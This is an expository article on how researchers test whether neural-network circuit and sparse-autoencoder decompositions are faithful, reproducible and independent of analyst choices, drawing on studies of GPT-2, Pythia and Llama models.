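# Testing Whether a Neural Network's Modular Decomposition Is Consistent and Free of Analyst Bias

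## What is a modular decomposition of a neural network, and how can one be wrong?

A modular decomposition of a neural network is a division of the trained network into parts, usually with a claim about what each part does. Developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output), so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out afterwards what goes on inside. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field's usual procedure as three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses.

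A mistake in the division undermines the later steps, because a careful description of a part is of little use if the network has no such part. The units that the architecture already names make poor parts. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, and so do the larger units called attention heads. Researchers therefore search for better parts with algorithms, whose settings they have to choose. This raises the question of whether the parts they report belong to the network or come from the method and the person using it.

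### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Finally, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, with higher logits for more probable tokens.

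Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that all these components communicate through one running total, the residual stream. Each head and each MLP block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the final state is just a sum:

final state = token embeddings + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

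The same holds at intermediate layers, so the input to any component is the sum of what every earlier component wrote. An analyst can change one contribution to that sum and leave the others alone. It is therefore natural to draw the model as a computation graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that can receive its output.

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, is still the usual test subject for circuit work. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block. That gives 144 head nodes and 12 MLP nodes, plus one node each for the input and output. A head uses its input in three ways: the query and key determine which positions it draws information from, and the value determines what information it carries over. Researchers commonly count these as three separate edges. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*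 (2024) counts 32,491 edges in total: 28,512 between heads, 3,744 between a head and an MLP block or the input, 78 among the MLP blocks and the input, and 157 into the output.

The graph is partly a matter of convention, since the same network can be drawn with very different numbers of edges. With one edge per pair of components instead of three, the same calculation gives 11,611 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that the graph for a typical short prompt has about 590,000 edges when each node has a separate copy at every token position.

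### Four kinds of parts

A circuit is a subset of a network's computation graph that researchers claim accounts for one of the network's behaviours. The best-known example concerns indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56. They traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

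Clustering starts from the network's connections and doesn't require the analyst to choose a behaviour first. The analyst treats neurons as points, links pairs that have strong weights between them or correlated activity, and runs an algorithm that looks for groups with many links inside and few links out. Such a group is a module in the sense that its units interact more with one another than with the rest of the network. Showing that it is also a module in the other common sense, a set of units that together perform one function, requires separate evidence. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies the same procedure to larger units, GPT-2's attention heads. A statistical test kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible head-to-head edges, and the clustering algorithm divided the resulting graph into five communities.

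Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give up on the architecture's own units. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations, the internal values it computes on a given input, as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and on any one input nearly all the a's are zero. The dictionary items are called latents. As a hypothetical example, one latent might be active only where a name occurs for the second time, even though no single neuron responds only to that.

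Parameter components are pieces of a network's weights. The analyst looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, each meant to carry out one mechanism. Suppose a network uses the same heads to copy repeated names and to close open brackets. Circuit diagrams for the two tasks would contain the same heads. A successful parameter decomposition would split each head's weights into a piece for names and a piece for brackets.

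### One step of activation patching

Most methods for finding circuits build on activation patching: replacing an internal value with the value it takes on a different input and observing how the output changes. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the widely used TransformerLens software library, gives actual numbers for a pair of IOI prompts.

1. Clean run. The model processes "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and the analyst saves all the activations. The logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John" by 3.34.
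2. Corrupted run. The second "John" becomes "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. "Mary" minus "John" is now −3.20.
3. Patched run. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the analyst overwrites the output of one head with its saved value from the clean run. Everything after that head is computed afresh.

Suppose the difference in the patched run is −1.24 (a made-up number). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) expresses the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Here that is (−1.24 + 3.20) / (3.34 + 3.20), or 0.30, so the head restores about 30% of the behaviour. The analyst then repeats the patched run for every other head. To test an edge instead of a head, the analyst changes only the head's contribution to a single later component.

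One can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see what breaks. This is a form of ablation, which means removing a part's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the two directions can give different results. Suppose a component C works only if both A and B do. Restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't repair C, because B is still corrupted, so A looks irrelevant. Corrupting A in the clean run breaks C, so A looks essential. If either A or B is enough for C, the results are reversed, and A looks important when restored but irrelevant when corrupted.

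They also stress that patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences about the shops should end with a person's name, so a head that only signaled "a name comes next" would have much the same output in both runs. It would score close to zero even if the model's prediction depended heavily on it.

### How the automated methods choose edges

Testing tens of thousands of edges by hand is hopeless, so researchers have automated the search.

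*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted value and measures how much further the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. If the increase is below a threshold τ, which the analyst sets, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. Because each deletion changes the graph used in later tests, the order of testing can affect which edges remain. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

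Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of separate tests with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in an edge's value between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient, which is how steeply the performance measure responds to a tiny change in that value. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge, and the analyst keeps the top k edges. The estimate is rough, and on one small model the EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on average.

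The gradient can also be near zero at the clean prompt even when the full change has a large effect, and EAP then scores an important edge near zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed EAP-IG, short for EAP with integrated gradients, to fix this. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs (five in the paper) and otherwise computes the score in the same way.

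Mask training treats the search as an optimisation problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) freezes the model's weights and gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 (use the corrupted value) and 1 (use the real one). Gradient descent tunes all these numbers together to find a circuit that is small and performs well, and a final rounding step keeps or removes each edge. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) masks nodes instead. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that mask training usually finds sparser circuits than the other approaches, but that its results are somewhat random and sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

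### Measuring overlap

Researchers usually compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, or overlap, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no edges in common score 0. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, they contain 150 different edges in total, so their overlap is 50/150, or one third. A difference in size also lowers the score. If every edge of a 50-edge circuit is also in a 100-edge circuit, their overlap is still only 0.5.

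A low overlap score should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for dissimilar solutions to the IOI task and found two subgraphs of GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both perform it perfectly. The subgraphs share 96 of their 2,351 combined edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of roughly 2%.

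### Three ways to be wrong

The parts may change when someone repeats the analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample of prompts. A new sample can give a different estimate, and a single published diagram doesn't show this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) starts from the finding that EAP-IG produces significantly different circuits when the analyst draws new prompts from the same distribution.

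The parts may also depend on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices that go into a circuit: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the source of corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, the seed (which selects the prompts in that study) and the granularity, or how finely the analyst defines the parts. One complete set of these choices is a specification. Two acceptable options for each choice would make 256 specifications, which may produce different circuits. For example, Zhang and Nanda tested two common ways of corrupting IOI prompts, using the probability of the right answer as their metric. Patching flagged one of the three name movers when they swapped a name, but none when they added random noise to the name instead.

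Analyst bias in this sense can occur even when a researcher acts in good faith. Trying twenty settings and publishing the most appealing circuit is bias in the everyday meaning of the word. But a careful researcher who picks one defensible setting in advance and reports the circuit it yields has also let a choice shape the result, and readers cannot tell by how much until someone varies the setting.

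Finally, the structure may come from the method rather than the network. A clustering algorithm will typically divide even a network with shuffled weights into groups, and EAP with k set to 100 returns 100 edges whether or not the model has a compact mechanism for the task. The usual safeguard is to compare the result with a null model, which lacks the structure in question. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report a subtler case in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They ran ACDC on a copying task, once with common tokens and again with rarer ones, and got visibly different circuits. But the edges found in only one frequency band also helped on the others, which suggests that the model does not handle rare words by a separate route. They regard those edges as "byproducts of extraction", meaning that several edges would have worked and the pruning had to keep some of them.

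Passing one of these checks is only weak evidence that a decomposition would pass the others. The five communities of heads in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* stayed stable over ten seeds of the clustering algorithm, which is good evidence that they repeat. But an algorithm can impose the same artificial division on all ten runs. One community of 30 heads included two of the three name movers and all five of the model's induction heads (heads that help it continue a repeated sequence). This is stronger evidence that the division is real, because other researchers had worked out how to identify those heads by their behaviour.

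Instability across runs does not always mean the parts are wrong. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name when the regular name mover heads are knocked out. In a network with this kind of redundancy, two runs could return different circuits that both correctly describe something the model can do.

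## What do the standard tests of a circuit show?

Researchers usually test a circuit by itself before comparing it with another. They ablate everything outside the circuit, run what remains on the task, and compare its performance with the full model's. In 2022, Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for testing their IOI circuit this way, and later tests build on them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

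All three criteria use one quantity, F(C), the average gap between the right name's logit and the wrong name's when only circuit C is intact. To compute it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside C with its mean over sentences that follow the same templates but contain three unrelated names. This removes any trace of which name occurs twice but keeps what the sentences share. Writing M for the whole model and C∖K for the circuit with a set of nodes K ablated as well, the criteria are:

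- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of nodes in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every node v in the circuit, there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

On faithfulness the IOI circuit did well. It fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the behaviour.

The completeness test is needed because of the backup heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the model's logit difference dropped by only 5%. A circuit without the backup heads could still be faithful, but the same ablation would hurt its performance much more than the model's. Testing every subset K of the circuit is impossible in practice (26 heads alone have 67 million subsets), so they tested a sample. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small differences between circuit and model. But a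 greedy search, which added nodes to K one at a time to maximize the difference, reached 3.09. That is most of the model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit is not strictly complete.

In the minimality test, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for a suitable K, though some changed it by little more than that.

Wang and colleagues also scored a cruder circuit that lacked the backup heads and the "negative" name movers, which push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation. Random knockouts and knockouts of whole classes of heads easily showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete.

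### Two circuits with perfect scores

This can happen in a small invented network that outputs 1 if a sentence contains the same name twice and 0 otherwise. The network has two routes to the answer. In the first, head A compares the names directly. In the second, head B1 marks each name's position and head B2 uses the marks to find a repeat. The network outputs 1 if either route gives 1. The analyst ablates a route by setting it to 0, the value it has on a sentence without repeats.

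| Intact parts | Output, repeated name | Output, no repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B1 and B2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither route | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits are perfectly faithful, neither has an unnecessary part, and they share no parts. An analyst who found A first would see a score of 100% and no sign of the other circuit. The score shows that A is enough to do the task, but not that it is the only circuit that can.

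The completeness test does detect the problem here. With A ablated, the circuit outputs 0 on a repeated name while the network still outputs 1. But the analyst has to try the right K, and for the IOI circuit only the greedy search found the worst cases.

In 2022, the redundancy reported for the IOI task was some backup heads. Researchers have since deliberately searched for alternative circuits, by exhaustive counting in tiny networks and by optimisation in GPT-2. Chen, Jin and colleagues used optimisation to find their two perfect but barely overlapping subgraphs. A high faithfulness score is therefore much weaker evidence for a particular circuit than it once seemed.

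### Comparing a circuit with chance

A gap of 0.46 is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three ideals into statistical tests: the circuit should perform as well as the model, removing it should remove the ability, and it should contain no redundant edges.

They examined six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the right circuit is known in advance. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, a "greater-than" circuit for completing a span of years, a "docstring" circuit for predicting argument names in Python documentation, and an induction circuit for continuing repeated sequences.

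Shi and colleagues' equivalence test counts the prompts on which the circuit outscores the full model. If the two are equivalent, each should score higher on about half the prompts. The test allows a margin of ten percentage points either way and uses a binomial distribution as the reference.

To test independence, they ablated the circuit and ran the rest of the model. If the circuit held everything relevant, the remainder's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts. They measured the relationship with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear dependence, and built the reference distribution by shuffling the full model's scores among the prompts.

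The minimality test removes one edge and records the average change in score. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges, which presumably did nothing useful. They repeated this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others. A necessary edge should matter more than at least 90% of these dummy edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence (prompts won) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
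|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass on minimality is doubtful, because an appendix to the same paper counts fewer than half of its edges as significant.

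These failures are less serious than they look, because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the full model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that did 1% worse on every prompt would fail. Passes also need caution, because a circuit passes when the data give no good reason to reject it. This is more likely with few prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real defect.

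Redundancy can also make it impossible for a circuit to pass every test. In the invented network, A alone fails the independence test because B1 and B2 still track the full network perfectly. A, B1 and B2 together pass that test but fail this version of minimality, because cutting a single edge in one route changes nothing while the other route works. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality avoids this problem by letting the analyst ablate the other route first. The IOI circuit includes eight backup heads, so part of its failure may reflect real redundancy in GPT-2 rather than edges that were included needlessly. Still, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

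The circuits mostly passed a set of looser tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Ablating any of the four trained-model circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of its model. This is good evidence that the circuits are far from arbitrary. Strangely, though, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This happened when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros.

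### How the score moves with the measurement

That sensitivity to the ablation turned out to be general. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) surveyed seven earlier studies and found no two used the same combination of methodological choices. They then rescored existing circuits under different combinations.

The IOI circuit gives the clearest example of how the score changes with the ablation method. Wang and colleagues defined the circuit by its edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes, and it scored 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is awkward because edge ablation matches the proposed circuit more closely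 than node ablation does.

Ablating with values from a single different prompt gave lower scores than ablating with averages. Ablating at every token position also gave lower scores than distinguishing positions as the circuit does. Averaging over more sentences raised the score.

The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Take two invented prompts on which the model's logit differences are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Summing the differences before dividing gives 4.0/4.5, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero.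 Since an average near 100% can result from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others, Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case too.

Circuits made of SAE latents can also score far from 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuit logit differences of 3.48 times the full model's for one type of ambiguous sentence in the small model Pythia-70m, and 0.07 times for another type in a Gemma model. Including more latents moved the scores towards 100%, though not steadily.

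Different ablations may simply test different claims, and Miller and colleagues partly agree. In their example, a Tracr model computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x, and one edge carries only information about token positions. Because that information is the same in every prompt, patching in the edge's value from another prompt preserves it, and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero destroys the information, so under that test the edge has to be included. Conmy and colleagues had graded three discovery methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used or approximated patching from other prompts. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when they worked on edges and were graded against the circuit that matched their own ablation.

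For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that determine that the next word is a name. If the analyst takes those components for granted, mean ablation is the better fit. This reply explains some conflicting scores, but only if the analyst states the claim precisely, and it doesn't justify one order of averaging over another.

### Testing what each part computes

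A faithfulness score tests the choice of parts but not their labels. Wang and colleagues would have got 87% even if they had been wrong about what every head does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test the labels as well.

In causal scrubbing, the analyst first writes the explanation as a small graph and matches its nodes to parts of the network. Suppose the inputs are three numbers. The explanation is that part A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, part D computes whether either does, and nothing else matters. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A should give the same result on both inputs. Replacing A's activation on one with its activation on the other should therefore leave the network's performance unchanged. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once, working backwards from the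 output, and fills the supposedly irrelevant parts with activations from random inputs. If performance drops, something in the explanation is wrong or missing.

Redwood Research applied this test to a small transformer that judges whether parentheses balance. On a scale where 100% is the original model's loss (its prediction error) and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, two partial versions of their explanation scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. The full version permitted more swaps, so it had more chances to fail. For induction heads in a two-layer language model, the simple textbook explanation scored 35%. Revisions that let information flow along extra paths raised the score to 86%.

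False explanations can still pass. If every repeated word in the data is a name, "A detects repeated words" and "A detects repeated names" permit the same swaps, so they get the same result. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out parts that suppress the behaviour, such as the negative name movers.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind the method, later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what the percentages meant. He came to see the low scores as a negative result about interpretability that helped persuade the team to give up that line of work. He now prefers to judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task. Another researcher replied that published explanations of small networks doing modular arithmetic had held up well under causal scrubbing.

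Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, ask for more. In their scheme an explanation is a readable program with the same number of steps as the network. The analyst must also supply two translations for each step: α turns activations into the program's symbols, and γ turns symbols back into activations. Four axioms must then hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

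- Prefix equivalence: after i steps from the start, the network's state, translated by α, equals the program's state.
- Component equivalence: the same holds when the program starts step i from the network's own translated state.
- Prefix replaceability: if the program does the first i steps and the network finishes from the γ translation, the final answer stays the same.
- Component replaceability: the final answer also stays the same if the program does only step i.

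As a formula, with t for the network's steps and h for the program's, prefix equivalence is:

Pr[αᵢ(tᵢ(…t₁(x))) = hᵢ(…h₁(α₀(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε

The replaceability axioms resemble older tests in that they check only the final output, while the equivalence axioms compare the steps in between. In one case, the two kinds of test favored different accounts of the same network. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. They traced the decision to 34 neurons and compared two accounts of when these fire. In the simpler account, each neuron fires if any assignment on its own list satisfies the formula. The other account uses decision trees. The simpler account got the final answer wrong on about 0.3% of formulas, against 1.3% for the trees, but it got the neurons' pattern of activity wrong on 31%, against 18%.

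The axioms still leave the analyst to decide when two internal states count as the same. In the logic network, the first step matched almost perfectly (ε below 0.00004) when "a or b" counted as equal to "b or a", but ε was 0.85 when it didn't. An established account of a network that does modular addition passed with ε of 0.0003 when states with the same effect on later steps counted as equal. When the comparison rounded values to one decimal place, ε was 1.

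The analyst also has some choice in the translations. Suppose a network computes 1/x at some step, for positive x, and the analyst claims that the step holds x instead. Causal scrubbing cannot detect the error, because inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x. Palumbo and colleagues show that their axioms can detect it if the analyst restricts α and γ to linear functions. Without that restriction, α can do the division, so the wrong explanation passes.

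## Does the same method find the same parts twice?

The tests so far each score a single decomposition. Another check is to rerun the method after changing something that shouldn't matter, such as which prompts were sampled, and see whether it finds the same parts. This doesn't require a theory of what the parts do. A part that is missing from the second run may still be real, like GPT-2's backup heads.

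### Circuits from resampled prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard trace how the choice of prompts affects each step of a typical circuit search.

The search begins with a score for each edge on each prompt. Take a clean prompt x, its corrupted partner x′, and a performance measure Y such as the logit difference. The score of edge e is:

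S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e patched from x′) − Y(x)

The score has an exact value for any one pair of prompts but varies from pair to pair, so it is a random variable with a mean and a spread across all the prompts that fit the task. The analyst wants that mean but can only estimate it by averaging over a dataset. The analyst then applies a cut-off to these averages to select the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 small only for IOI and the greater-than task, because the computation is slow. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's quick estimates, it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation itself adds noise.

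Averaging over 100 prompts cuts the spread to a tenth, so a wide spread isn't necessarily a problem. But small errors can still change which edges make the cut-off. Suppose two edges have true means of 0.050 and 0.048, and each has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts (all invented numbers). With 100 prompts, each average is typically off by about 0.005. If the errors are independent and the circuit has room for only one of the two edges, the diagram will show the weaker one in about 39% of samples.

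To see how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset, drawing prompts with replacement so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They ran EAP-IG on each sample and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits. They also tried paraphrased prompts and fresh data from a broader generator. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, and the models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

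| What changed between runs | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Fresh data | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The mildest change, bootstrap resampling, unexpectedly reduced overlap the most. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than individual edges are to sampling noise. The three averages don't cover the same cases, because there were no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. But the gap is wider on the five combinations of model and task that all three rows cover, where the overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The circuit errors suggest a different explanation. Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits were wrong on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% with fresh data. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the datasets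 probably differ in some other way too.

The scores behind the 0.561 average also vary widely. GPT-2 small scored a perfect 1.00 on subject–verb agreement because its circuit was a single edge. On IOI and greater-than, the Llama models scored between 0.33 and 0.42. Perhaps the fairest case is GPT-2 small on IOI, where the circuits were wrong on only 11% of prompts but overlapped by just 0.67.

### Seven settings on the same data

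Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and varied the method. For each task, they compared the circuits from seven settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "median" circuit, which is identical to one or two of the seven. In the table's row labels, "sum" and "median" are ways of combining scores, and the last term is the type of ablation. One version of EAP-IG blends the inputs and the other blends the internal activations, while "clean-corrupted" averages the gradient at the two endpoints only. The number of edges is in brackets.

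| Setting | Greater-than | IOI | Subject–verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, patching | 0.417 (23) | 0.286 (3) | 0.536 (18) |
| EAP-IG activations, sum, patching | 0.098 (17) | 0.125 (12) | 0.531 (24) |
| EAP-IG inputs, median, patching | 0.086 (10) | 1.000 (6) | 0.840 (21) |
| EAP-IG inputs, sum, mean | 1.000 (28) | 0.182 (7) | 0.960 (24) |
| EAP-IG inputs, sum, mean by position | 0.298 (33) | 1.000 (6) | 0.808 (22) |
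| EAP-IG inputs, sum, patching | 0.571 (16) | 0.182 (7) | 1.000 (25) |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, patching | 0.419 (16) | 0.071 (9) | 0.577 (16) |

These circuits are so small that a difference of a few edges changes the overlap a lot. The lowest overlap, 0.071, is between a circuit of nine edges and a circuit of six that share only one. The 0.571 for greater-than is less worrying than it looks, because all 16 edges of that circuit are also in the 28-edge median circuit. On IOI, each of the seven circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences are between circuits that don't explain the behaviour anyway.

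The 0.086 result is harder to dismiss. That circuit shares only three edges with the median circuit for greater-than, yet their circuit errors are nearly the same (0.20 and 0.19), so an analyst who looked only at the error would have no reason to prefer either.

Still, the edges are far from random. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the circuits differ in which edges they include from a small pool. The most common edge, from a late MLP block to the output, was in 91.5% of the circuits.

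### How much of the instability is noise?

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. They measured instability, which means that the circuit changes when the data or settings do. Non-identifiability means that several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. It could cause instability, but so could a small sample or a crude approximation, which an analyst can address. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold.

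Some of the instability seems avoidable. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Frank Zhengqing Wu, Francesco Tonin and Volkan Cevher trace part of it to how EAP-IG computes scores. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's value, which gives every step between the corrupted and clean inputs the same weight. Their alternative, CEAP (conductance-based EAP), weights each gradient by the change in that step. Suppose an edge's value rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where it is 5. EAP-IG gives a score of 3 × 1 = 3, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is closer to the edge's real contribution.

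Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits found from each in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, often more, and were about equally faithful. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which reran circuit searches on image-recognition transformers with different seeds, found that stability also rose steadily with the number of images.

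Neither remedy works if the model handles different prompts by different routes. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Averaging over both groups produces a blend that depends on the mix of templates. The low overlap between groups seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 on paraphrased prompts, but that figure excludes the subject–verb task and compares circuits averaged over whole datasets, which may each have contained a similar mix.

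*CIRCUS* (2026) reports how often each edge recurs across a range of pruning thresholds, instead of publishing a single circuit.

### Matching SAE latents across seeds

Researchers usually train SAEs with different seeds, which set the random initial weights. They then have to decide when two latents count as the same. Latents come in no particular order, so latent 500 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another.

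Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They call a latent shared if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7.

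A similarity of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, is a strict threshold in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that matched latents behave alike. For latents with a match in every other seed, the median correlation between the activations of the two partners was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

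Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs from different random seeds on an MLP block of the small model Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 33,000 latents, and the two SAEs shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model given that description could predict where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, was active on characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features a model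 uses.

The percentages depend heavily on how the SAE is built and trained. Paulo and Belrose found less sharing with larger dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and more sharing after longer training. Lim and colleagues, working on the even smaller Pythia-70m, counted a latent as stable if its decoder vector had a match in both of two other seeds. The stable share was 64% with 64 active latents per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Most latents at 256 were rarely or never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

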